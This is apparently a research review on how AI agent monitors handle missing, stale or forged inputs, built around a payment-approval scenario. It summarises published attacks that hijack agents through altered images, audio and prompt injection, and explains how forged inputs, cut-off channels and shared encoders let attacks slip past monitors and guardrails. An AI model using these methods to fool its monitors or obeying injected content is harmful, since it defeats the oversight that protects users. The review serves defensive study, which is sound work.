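A screenshot's time stamp has to record when the software captured it, because a stamp added on delivery would make an old screenshot look new. How old a screenshot can safely be depends on how often the page changes. If a list of invoices reloads at random, once a minute on average, the chance that it has reloaded within *a* seconds of the screenshot is 1 − e^(−a/60). This is 37% after 28 seconds, roughly the length of an average step in the DeAction tests, and 1.7% after one second. Taking a new screenshot just before the agent clicks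 therefore removes most of the risk.

A screenshot can be recent and still be taken too early, before the screen has finished changing, as with cua. The harness could wait until two captures in a row match. It should compare only the part of the screen that matters for the payment, because an advertisement that keeps moving elsewhere would otherwise make it wait forever.

**Sequence numbers** are particularly useful for sound, because a presence mask still contains a 1 when only part of a recording arrives. If the recorder numbers each second of a call, a gap in the middle shows up as a jump in the numbers, say from 40 to 55. A recording that ends early has no jump, so the harness has to compare its length with the call length in the phone system's log.

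If a click should have opened a new page but the next screenshot is identical to the last, either the click failed or the screen has frozen. Wu and colleagues recommend checking for repeated or stale states but didn't test such a check. In 26 of the 40 applications that Shao and colleagues studied, the agent could keep repeating an action without checking whether it had achieved anything.

To tell a failed click from a frozen picture, the harness could display a small counter on the desktop and check that it has advanced in each new screenshot. This would still miss a hang in the accounting program if the rest of the desktop kept working.

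**Comparison with the live window.** Just before the click, the harness queries the operating system for the top window at the click location and takes a new screenshot of the area around the button. This would have exposed the panel that intercepted the WhatsApp click. These checks would miss one of the RealGUINoise disturbances, an invisible frame that covers a web page and catches clicks, because the frame is part of the browser window. To detect it, the harness would also have to query the browser for the top page element at that location.

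If the check is too strict, it blocks good actions. The web agent LaVague rejected a button because something covered its centre, although other parts of the button were still clickable.

An operator can look for missing checks before the agent runs. Shao and colleagues built MalvaGuard, a program that searches an agent's source code for tools that act without verifying the state of the screen or the result. On 20 further applications, it found 86 of 112 known defects, and 64 of its 150 reports were false. In the web agent Skyvern, it found a function that reports an action as complete without looking at the page again. Searching source code can't detect a screen feed that breaks during a run.

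**Image-quality scores.** A simple sharpness score measures how strongly neighbouring pixels differ, since blur makes them more alike. An average over the whole screen can miss damage to a small but important area. The account number in the earlier example takes up about 0.2% of the screen, so smearing it completely would barely change the average. The harness should score the area with the payment details separately.

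A low score doesn't always mean the picture is useless. In tests by Kang and colleagues, much lower resolution didn't harm Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance. A sensible way to set the threshold is to degrade old screenshots by varying amounts and find the point at which the monitor starts to misread the digits.

### A learned fault detector in a simulated drone system

An operator can train a model to recognise faulty inputs instead of relying on a fixed rule. In *M3F-UAV*, Gao, Ying and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for a system that locates drones and chooses the best radio beam for them. The system's four channels are colour pictures, depth maps, laser scans and radio signal measurements.

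A separate encoder turns the input of each channel m into features Z^m. A small classifier D_m then labels the channel:

s_m = D_m(Z^m),

where 1 means failed and 0 means working. The gate removes every channel labelled 1 and passes the rest to the main model, which has learned to cope with missing channels through random dropping during training. In effect, the gate corrects the presence mask, because it treats a channel that arrived in a useless state as missing.

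Gao and colleagues simulated the city scenes, the radio signals and all of the faults. They blacked out the pictures and depth maps completely to imitate darkness, and added strong noise to the laser and radio data. The table shows how often the system chose the best beam when one channel had failed. With all channels working, it did so in 89.24% of cases.

| Failed channel | Faulty input kept | Faulty input removed |
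|---|---|---|
| Colour pictures | 53.55% | 81.90% |
| Depth maps | 52.04% | 84.66% |
| Laser scans | 77.37% | 86.16% |
| Radio measurements | 39.73% | 78.25% |

A corrupted channel is clearly worse than a missing one in this system. The figures are much less informative about the detector. The last column is identical to the published averages for systems that never had the channel, as one would expect if the gate caught every fault, but Gao and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

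The false alarm rate matters because the gate can also remove a healthy channel. Losing working radio measurements lowers the score by about 11 points (89.24 − 78.25), and keeping faulty ones lowers it by a further 38.5 (78.25 − 39.73). Suppose the radio channel fails in 1% of cases and the gate catches every failure. The average gain from the gate is then 0.01 × 38.5, or 0.385 points, and the average loss at a false alarm rate f is 0.99 × 11 × f. The gain and loss are equal when f is about 3.5%. Above that rate, the system would choose better beams without the gate.

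Complete blackness is about the easiest picture fault to recognise, and the tests didn't include glare, fog or a partly covered lens. A frozen picture would probably go undetected, because the classifier judges each input separately and an old picture has normal features. An operator could train a similar detector on blurred and cropped versions of old payment screenshots, but the detector would still need time stamps to catch out-of-date screenshots.

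### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise constantly. It uses only cameras to detect and respond to the road ahead. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into FSD after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. The agency is examining whether the system fails to notice conditions such as glare, fog and dust, or warns the driver too late. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal.

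The first stage covered an estimated 2.41 million vehicles. The second covers about 3.2 million, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on an Electrek report. The item describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

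The broader claim that the detection system is defective is still an allegation. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns", but does not conclude that a defect exists or that one caused the nine crashes.

Tesla began updating the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it. That doesn't mean it would have prevented three crashes, and Tesla was judging its own product. The analysis also suggests that the improved detector would have made no difference in the other six incidents.

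Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. This would improve the picture, leaving less degradation for the detector to find. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the updated system or in which vehicles.

The nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because they include only cases that ended in a crash. The number of times it warned a driver correctly, or for no reason, isn't public. The count of nine may also be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

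In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA asks for counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector, and a list of the conditions the detector cannot recognise. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. An operator could ask the same questions about any fault detector in a monitor.

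In its request, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. Even a correct detection can fail to prevent harm if the driver overlooks the warning. NHTSA separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer. The case was still open on 22 July, and no answer, recall or closure seems to have become public since.

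### When a fault removes its own traces

A camera-based fog detector must work from pictures that the fog has already degraded. Thin fog leaves signs, such as low contrast, but thick fog may hide the car in front so completely that the picture looks like an empty grey road. By Ferrando's condition for a sufficient view, no detector that receives only that picture can then distinguish a hidden car from an empty road.

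A warning sign can also weaken as the input gets worse. This happened to the small model's word probabilities in Ferdous's darkest photographs. The onlooker in AgentHijack has the same problem because it relies on screenshots of the same screen and has no other view if the screen capture fails.

In the payments office, compression might turn the 8 in €8,400 into a sharp, clean-looking 3, and the monitor would read €3,400 with high confidence. A frozen screenshot of a form is identical to a live one, and harmless, until someone edits the form. After that, the screenshot is out of date, but this can't be detected from the picture alone.

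At least one check should use information from outside the channel it checks. This could be the capture time, the length of the call in the phone log, or an independent sensor, which costs more. But these records can fail along with the channel. If the capture software crashes, for example, it may stop producing time stamps as well as pictures. The harness should treat a missing time stamp as a fault and never fill it in with the current time.

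Adding checks increases false alarms. If five independent checks each give a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one will do so in 4.9% of steps. Over a run of 20 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. Running all five only before the click on "Pay" keeps the chance of a false alarm from them at 4.9% per payment. Checks that need less compute, such as checking the screenshot's age, can cover the other steps.

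## What can an attacker gain by faking or cutting off an input?

An attacker chooses which payment to target, when, and which input to fake or cut off, whereas an ordinary fault may hit an honest payment as easily as a fraudulent one. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice whose picture misleads the agent, or make sure nobody records the supplier's call.

Attacks differ in what the attacker can tamper with, what the attacker must know, and what the researchers count as success. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the model's internals, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can only use the system as an ordinary user would. White-box attacks are realistic against open models, which anyone can download. Most of the experiments below target agents or general-purpose models, and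 only a few include something close to a monitor.

### One altered image on a web page

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced the Agent Robustness Evaluation, which traces how an attack spreads through an agent's components. They wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena, a set of realistic shopping, classifieds and forum sites. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change one image or one piece of text in their own listing. The image changes are too slight for people to notice and affect less than 5% of the screenshot. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants, such as putting a particular product in the cart.

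The highest success rate was 67%, against an agent based on GPT-4V. For GPT-4o, success depended on what the attacker knew and on the image captions, which were meant to help the agent but also made it easier to attack. The attack worked 31% of the time when a small open model wrote the captions and the attacker knew that model's internals. It worked 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and 10% when there were no captions.

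*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher success rates with an attack called WebMirage. The attacker again controls one image, such as a product photo, and can't change the page's code or the user's request, but must know the agent's software and its model's internals in advance. Han and colleagues used 2,250 tasks in which the agent normally chose a different item, and counted an attack as successful only when the browser clicked the attacker's item.

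WebMirage succeeded in 85.4% to 96.2% of these steps across four agent set-ups. By the same measure, the image attack from 2024 succeeded in 9% to 16%, so its original 67% isn't directly comparable. The table shows where WebMirage did worse.

| Condition | Success per step |
|---|---|
| The agent SeeAct on 13 public websites, average of five models | 90.0% |
| Home-service websites only | 69.0–80.1% |
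| Home-service websites with a new page arrangement | 60.9–74.9% |
| A close relative of the model the attacker prepared for | 81.2–93.5% |
| A model from a different family | 4.5–23.8% |
| Page images compressed as JPEGs | 75.2% |

The rates may be lower on home-service sites because pictures there are often smaller and users' requests depend more on written details such as experience. The researchers visited real sites but swapped the image inside their own browser, so the sites could not compress or reject it. They attacked only open models. For a commercial model whose internals are secret and that has no open model in its family, the rates for a different family are probably the better guide.

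Once SeeAct had chosen the attacker's item, it usually completed the purchase or booking. The attack succeeded from start to finish in 86.9% of tasks. SeeAct chose the altered image in only 1.8% of steps where it was visible but irrelevant to the request, so its behavior on other requests rarely revealed the attack.

One of the defences, WebGuard, is a monitor that rates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. The average attack success rate stayed at 91.9% with WebGuard in place, because buying a different product isn't dangerous in itself. A payment to the wrong supplier looks just as ordinary, so a monitor has to compare it with the order to catch it.

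A defence designed against WebMirage gave every item on the page a random label. It cut the attack's success from 93.8% to 11.7% on shopping tasks, but the agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 15.9%.

### Pictures that trigger a whole program

Besides causing wrong clicks, an attacker may want to run code on the agent's computer. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, studied malicious image patches, which cause an agent on a Windows computer to write and run a short program of the attacker's choice. The attacker controls about a seventh of the screen, for example through a wallpaper or a social media post, and must know the model's internals. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote the intended program exactly.

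A patch prepared for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that exact pair. With other requests on the same screenshot, it worked between 31% and 100% of the time, and it never worked when the rest of the screen changed. Patches prepared for many screens and requests worked on every new combination when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 75–90% of the time when the model sampled words according to their probabilities. One patch fooled three Llama models it was prepared for but failed on a fourth from the same series. WebMirage carried over better between related models, so an operator can't assume that an attack will work on a related model or that it will fail.

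Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a verifier that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, so that no picture can influence it. It should work well when the action is a readable command. For example, a program that overloads the computer's memory clearly has nothing to do with summarising a web page. The verifier would be much less useful against WebMirage, because a click is hard to judge without seeing the screen.

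### Attacks on text and images together

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model should treat only as data. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes CrossInject, an attack that does this through text and images at once. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals but can change the image, a document or web page that the agent reads, and even the user's typed request, which is more access than most outsiders would have.

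The researchers tested their attack, CrossInject, by trying to divert two simple agents, one for recipes and one for poems, to unrelated work. They report that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks, by an average of at least 26.4 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from comparing it with weak attacks, including an image-only one that never succeeded. Across the 16 published comparisons, CrossInject succeeded an average of 62% of the time, compared with 40% for simply planting the instruction in the document or web page.

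They also tried to make a small vehicle ignore a stop sign. The text attack alone worked in four of ten trials, and the combined attack worked in nine of ten. There were few trials, but the results fit the others. An image that achieves little by itself can still strengthen a text attack, so testing each channel separately may miss the danger.

### Attacks through recorded sound

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, attacked 13 models that take sound directly as input. The attacker needs access to the model's internals and can alter a recording the model will process, such as a meeting or an online video, but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. The changes are hard for a listener to notice.

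The AudioHijack attack could make a model refuse the user's request, pass on false information, download a file or email the user's calendar to the attacker. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on requests the attacker had not prepared for. The model Voxtral-Mini often prompted the user for confirmation before sending an email, which reduced the attack's success rate on that task to 59%.

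Recordings prepared on open models also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral that use versions of the same models. For two of these agents, the average success rate was between 52% and 98%, depending on the attacker's goal. The researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on the open version, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower.

The supplier's call to the payments office is this kind of material, because the caller controls part of the recording. A phone line would distort the sound, which might weaken the attack. An operator could still reduce the risk by giving the monitor's recording-reader no tools, so that a hijacked reader could only return a false transcript.

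### Why a fake is harder to catch than noise

If a fraudster alters the invoice picture, the presence mask is still correctly (1, 1, 1). The screenshot is recent and sharp and shows the right window, so every check from the previous section could pass. Unlike noise, which removes information and so often makes a model less certain, a good fake adds information that points to the wrong answer.

On one task in the CrossInject experiments, the prepared image raised the attack's success rate by 6 to 28 points compared with an unaltered image. Random noise of the same strength changed it by no more than three points. Testing a monitor with noisy screenshots therefore shows very little about how it would handle an attacker.

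An attack can also raise the model's confidence. Han and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to the attacker's command before and after they altered the image. For MiniCPM-V 2.5, a relative of the model they had prepared the attack for, the published figures imply that the typical probability of each word fragment rose from about 29% to 89%. A monitor that requests help only when the model is unsure would be less likely to do so during the attack than before it.

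*ConfGuard* (2026), which studies agents that plan machine maintenance from sensor readings, shows how a check can stop one kind of forgery and miss another. A comparison monitor checked whether each tool call was permitted and where its contents came from. When an attacker planted a false part number or similar detail, this monitor cut the attack's success rate from 18% to zero. But the success rate stayed at 54% for falsified sensor readings, because the tool was permitted, the call was correctly written, and the number really had come from the sensor system.

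Even with a check on the width of the forecast's uncertainty range, the sensor attack still caused false alarms for 23.5% of healthy readings, rising to 92.5% when the attacker adapted to the check. With *ConfGuard*'s own check, which tests whether the forecast is physically plausible, the rates were 0.6% and 4.6%.

A monitor can also be misled when it compares two signals that both depend on the faked input. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports an example from models that use camera pictures to control robots. Under an attack on the picture, the monitor's consistency signal drifted together with the robot's action, so comparing the two revealed little. Similarly, an account number in the agent's notes will match a forged invoice if the agent copied the number from that invoice.

 

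### When a missing input is itself a warning

So far the attacker has left every channel running. Cutting one off puts a 0 in the mask, which may be evidence of an attack.

Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are unsafe, and screenshots are missing on 2% of safe steps and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are unsafe and 20 of those lack a screenshot. Of the 9,900 safe steps, 198 lack one. Bayes' rule gives

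P(unsafe | missing) = 20 / (20 + 198) ≈ 9.2%.

A missing screenshot raises the risk about ninefold before the monitor checks anything else. If the screenshot arrives, the risk falls slightly, to 0.8%.

The result depends on the ratio between how often screenshots are missing on unsafe steps and how often they are missing on safe ones. If the two rates were equal, the risk would stay at 1%. A missing screenshot also adds to other evidence. If payments into new accounts are already 5% likely to be unsafe and the original two rates apply to them, a missing screenshot raises that to about 34%.

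A monitor trained with randomly removed channels probably won't learn that a missing channel can be a warning sign. Random removal makes missing channels equally common in safe and unsafe examples, so the monitor learns that they don't help distinguish the two. Moayedikia's fusion rule also treats a missing channel as evidence for neither verdict. An operator who wants to use the warning has to estimate from real records how often channels are missing in safe and unsafe cases, then add that evidence separately.

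Those estimates will be rough. If 20 of 100 past unsafe steps lacked a screenshot, the true share could easily lie between 13% and 29%, so the risk that a step without a screenshot is unsafe could be between about 6% and 13%. An attacker can also weaken the signal by causing harmless outages first. If screenshots go missing on 10% of safe steps, that risk falls to 2%. The operator should therefore investigate a sudden rise in outages before recalibrating the monitor to accept it.

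### Cutting one channel to force the use of a weaker one

An attacker may cut off a channel to make the monitor rely on a less reliable one. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of forged payment requests when it has the call recording, and 30% when it has to rely on an emailed confirmation instead. If the recorder fails at random on 1% of payments, the monitor misses about 2.3% of forged requests. If the attacker can make the recorder fail every time, perhaps by asking to continue the call on a mobile phone, the monitor misses 30%.

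Separate thresholds for each presence mask don't prevent this, because the attacker chooses the mask. It is safer if losing an input never reduces what the company requires for approval. If a new account needs a confirmation by phone, a missing recording leaves that requirement unmet, however convincing the email is. Holding the payment protects the money, but it also helps an attacker who only wants to cause delays.

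An attacker can stop a model from using audio without breaking the recorder. One of AudioHijack's goals was "auditory blindness", in which the model behaves as if it can't hear the recording. Chen and colleagues tested this on the small model Gemma-3n by altering 15 seconds of a longer clip. The attack worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%.

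In such a case, the mask still contains a 1 for audio, but the monitor reports no sound. The harness can check for this mismatch. If the recording has normal volume and a separate speech recogniser finds words in it, the harness should treat the monitor's report as a possible attack rather than an ordinary missing input.

### Do extra channels make an attack harder?

A second channel lets the monitor check one input against another, but it also gives the attacker another input to exploit. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who simply buys an advert on a page the agent visits, knowing nothing about the agent's model or the user's request. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the advert. The table shows the success rates on VisualWebArena for agents that received a text outline of the page, with and without a screenshot.

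| Model | Text outline only | Outline and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 93.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 31.5% | 67.1% |

Screenshots made all three models more likely to click, but adding an input channel doesn't always have this effect. On browser tasks in OSWorld, adding the outline to a screenshot raised the click rate for Claude 3.7 from 47.1% to 64.7%, but lowered it for Claude 3.5 from 74.5% to 66.7%.

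*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found similar evidence for guardrails by comparing text-only versions with versions that also received an image. The image cut Llama Guard's false alarm rate from 21.7% to 11.7% when it checked the agent's plans. But the guardrails that received images also missed more attacks, apparently because the harmless image weakened the effect of warning signs in the text.

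Keeping the checks separate avoids this dilution. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a guardrail for screen-operating agents in which one check analyzes the image around the click and another analyzes the agent's reasoning. On 260 real screenshots, the guardrail scored 87.4% when either check could block the click and 69.9% when both had to agree to block it. An attacker has to fool both checks in the first setup but only one in the second.

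The price is more false alarms, as with any added check that can block an action by itself.

### When two channels fail for the same reason

If two channels each fail to reveal a problem 5% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If a tenth of each channel's failures instead come from a shared cause, that cause accounts for 0.5% of cases, and separate failures coincide in about 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.2%. Both channels then fail together in about 0.7% of cases, nearly three times as often as when their failures are independent.

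Adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps. If the three channels failed independently, they would all fail together 0.0125% of the time, but the shared cause alone makes them all fail 0.5% of the time. These figures also assume that failures happen by chance, whereas an attacker who finds the shared cause can trigger it every time.

An agent and its monitor can fail for the same reason if they receive the same screenshot or if their models use the same image encoder. In the WebMirage results, the attack succeeded at least 81% of the time on related models, which largely share their encoders and image preparation, and at most 24% of the time on models from other families. A monitor whose model comes from another family should therefore resist many attacks aimed at the agent. It offers less protection against an attacker who knows both models, since Aichberger and colleagues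 made one patch that worked on three models.

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing a shared input directly. They gave their web agent an evaluator, which either accepts a finished attempt or writes a critique so the agent can try again. In another version, a scoring component ranked the agent's proposed actions. The researchers supplied false image captions to the agent, the added component or both. The table shows how often the attacker's goal succeeded.

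| Which part received false captions | With an evaluator | With a scoring component |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, with no added component | 31% | 31% |
| Agent only | 25% | 26% |
| Agent and added component | 36% | 38% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |

The added component made the agent safer when the component received true captions, but less safe than having no check when it received the same false captions as the agent. A change of five to seven points is only 10 to 14 of the 200 tasks, so the comparisons with the 31% baseline are uncertain. The gap between true and false captions is larger, at 11 or 12 points, and appears with both components.

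The evaluator accepted more of the attacker's results, and it also rejected some good attempts with critiques that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. A monitor that can only block actions can't misdirect the agent with critiques, but DeAction possibly could, because it sends its explanation back to the agent.

### A driving guard that also uses radar

Using a different kind of sensor is one way to reduce shared failures. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a guard to TFv6, a driving agent that uses cameras, laser scans and radar. The guard checks each command just before it reaches the car and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies five safety rules.

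The main rule uses two checks for obstacles on the planned path. The camera check recognises only the kinds of object its network has learned, while the radar check detects anything solid. In one simulated scene, TFv6 mistook a painted wall for open road and drove towards it. The radar check triggered, but the camera check did not. The painted wall is much like a spoofed input because the image is sharp but its content is misleading.

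The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but the second has unfamiliar objects or layouts.

| Result on the unfamiliar routes | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
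| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points, and on familiar routes the share completed cleanly fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. With the guard, delays mostly replaced collisions. The study doesn't report results without the radar check, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from radar rather than the other rules. The scores for TFv6 on its own come from a public leaderboard, not a new run by the researchers.

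The guard isn't fully separate from the agent either. It takes the planned path, the detected objects and the radar readings from the same pass through the agent's software, so a failure in that software could affect both. The guard also ignores obstacles far from the planned path, so if the path is wrong, it could ignore obstacles that matter.

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter separation between a robot's guardrail and the model it checks. The two should share no parameters or training goals, and as little training data as possible. The guardrail should also observe the robot through separate channels, which may include extra sensors. This is a position paper with no experiments, but the results with shared captions support its main concern.

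Kim and colleagues acknowledge that independence is difficult to achieve when the guardrail is a large model. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data and may make the same mistakes. They call for ways to measure this dependence. An operator can start by running the agent's and monitor's models on the same attacked inputs and counting how often both fail. If each fails on 20% of the inputs and their failures are independent, both should fail on about 4%. A much higher figure means that the second model adds less protection than it seems to.

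How separate two channels are also depends on the type of failure. In the payments office, a second screen-capture program protects the monitor if the first one breaks, but both would copy a forged invoice. Reading the account number from the accounting program's database protects against a misleading screen image, but not against a false number the agent has already typed in. The bank details on file and a call to the supplier's known number don't depend on the invoice, so the fraudster would have to attack them separately.

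## When should the agent continue, ask for help or stop?

When an input fails just before a payment, a fail-open system pays and a fail-closed system refuses, but there are several options in between. The evidence on these options comes from proposed designs, simulations and studies of people who check agents' work. No study described here cuts off a monitor's input and compares the possible responses.

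### Options between paying and refusing

The easiest option is to capture the input again. Retries need a limit, because a harness that retries forever stops the payment without telling anyone. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built guardrails with such a limit for agents' calls to other software. When a guardrail rejects a call, it returns an explanation and the agent can try again. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history. The guardrails recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. These retries corrected the agent's own mistakes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often retries would fix broken screen captures, but the same sequence would work for them.

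A failed retry can also be evidence that a step is unsafe. In the last section's example, 20 of the 218 steps without a screenshot were unsafe, a risk of 9.2%. Suppose a retry restores the screenshot on 80% of the safe steps but on none of the unsafe ones, because an attacker keeps blocking the screenshot. About 40 safe steps and all 20 unsafe ones still lack a screenshot, so the risk among the remaining steps is about 34%. The harness should therefore report the number of failed retries to whoever decides next.

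If retrying doesn't work, the harness may be able to get the same fact through another channel. It could read the amount from the accounting program's database, or have someone phone the supplier on the number already on file. But the substitute may be weaker than the original. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) proposes a rule for agents that manage computer networks. A fallback mode may do less, automate less or use older data, but it must never silently weaken the safeguards for safety, authorisation or auditing. Under this rule, an email couldn't replace the phone confirmation.

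The agent can also continue with actions that someone can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin wherever the task permits them. In the payments office, the agent could save the payment as a draft while someone looks for the recording. The action has to be reversible in practice, though. If another program sends all saved drafts to the bank overnight, saving a draft only delays the payment. If the agent changes the bank details on file, someone can change them back, but any payments made in the meantime will have used the new account.

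Asking a person is already common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's web agent Operator requests confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service lets a person either approve an action or take back control and change the action's details. The agent has to ask before it takes an irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking afterwards only notifies the person and gives them no control.

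Some sources favor limiting how often agents ask for help. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a reviewer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* accepts logging low-risk navigation and checking it later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many requests can make a system less safe, because reviewers get tired. The best argument for continuing despite a lost input is that most of an agent's steps are harmless, and each unnecessary question uses up attention that reviewers may need for a dangerous step later.

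Stopping makes the most sense when the possible harm is large and irreversible and nobody is available to check. It also has downsides that are easy to overlook.

### Choosing by expected cost

Let p be the probability that the payment is wrong, H the harm if it is, A the cost of asking and S the cost of stopping. If asking or stopping always prevents the harm, the expected costs are

continue: p · H, ask: A, stop: S,

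and the cheapest available option is best.

Suppose the company can usually recover part of a wrong payment, so each one costs it €2,000 on average. Asking for help costs €50 in staff time and delay. Stopping costs €150, because someone has to restart the work and the supplier may charge a late fee.

| Risk | Harm | Continue | Ask | Stop | Best option | If nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
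| 1% | €2,000 | €20 | €50 | €150 | Continue | Continue |
| 9.2% | €2,000 | €184 | €50 | €150 | Ask | Stop |
| 9.2% | €1,000 | €92 | €50 | €150 | Ask | Continue |

If the harm would be €2,000, asking is cheaper than continuing once the risk exceeds 2.5% (50/2,000). If nobody is available to ask, stopping is cheaper than continuing once the risk exceeds 7.5%. A company can therefore fail open for some payments and fail closed for others without being inconsistent.

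How precisely the operator needs to know the risk depends on the thresholds. As the last section showed, the true risk behind the 9.2% estimate could be anywhere from about 6% to 13%. That whole range is above 2.5%, so asking is clearly right when a reviewer is available. But the range includes 7.5%, so the data aren't enough to decide whether to continue or stop at night, when the office is empty.

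Retrying first lowers the cost further. If a retry costs €2 and works as in the earlier example, about 27% of the payments still lack a screenshot and go to a reviewer. The average cost is 2 + 0.27 × 50, or about €16, compared with €50 for asking every time.

Reversible actions reduce the harm from mistakes. Suppose saving the payment as a draft until the next morning lets someone catch nine out of ten wrong payments. At a 9.2% risk of a wrong payment, the expected loss falls from €184 to about €18, so saving a draft is better than asking for help as long as the delay costs less than about €32.

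A prediction set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" can trigger this comparison but can't replace it, because the set may be the same for a €5 payment and a €50,000 one.

### When stopping is expensive or dangerous

An attacker who can trigger stops can use this rule against the company. If each stop costs €150, 100 stops cost the company €15,000 and may cost the attacker almost nothing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* concludes that a guard must limit how often it escalates if it is to resist such flooding. But if payments go through unchecked once the limit is reached, the attacker can flood the reviewer first and then submit the forged invoice. After that point, payments that need review should wait in a queue, with the most urgent first. Payments that don't need the lost input can continue.

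An ordinary outage can also overload the reviewer. If the call recorder fails for a day and 60 payments each need a ten-minute check, one reviewer needs ten hours. Asking then costs far more than €50, because the last supplier in the queue waits until the next day.

Interrupting an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose the agent has marked an invoice as paid but hasn't yet sent the money. If it stops there, the supplier receives nothing and the next run will probably skip the invoice. The harm depends on when the agent stops, so an operator should decide in advance at which points it can safely do so.

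Expected cost can also hide the risk of a catastrophic loss. A 1% chance of losing €2,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing €2 million both have an expected cost of €20, but the larger loss might bankrupt the company. For losses of that size, a rule that always requires complete inputs is easier to defend than a calculation based on uncertain probabilities.

### A simulated robot that stops by default

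Stopping at the wrong moment matters even more for robots, which may be holding something or moving near people. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and placed a governance layer between the agent and the robot. The layer checks each proposed action against a set of rules, monitors the robot while it acts, and can pause the action, undo it or hand control to a person.

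If the governance layer crashes, the system halts all actions. Qin and colleagues warn that this cautious default may itself cause failures when timing is critical. They didn't measure how often, because none of their experiments crashed the layer.

Across 1,000 random trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, but once an action was under way, it missed 38.7% of violations such as excessive force or entry into a forbidden zone. It detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, partly because its settings excluded this signal in most environments. Overall, the robot continued unsafely after 22.2% of violations, compared with 100% in the versions that only checked actions in advance.

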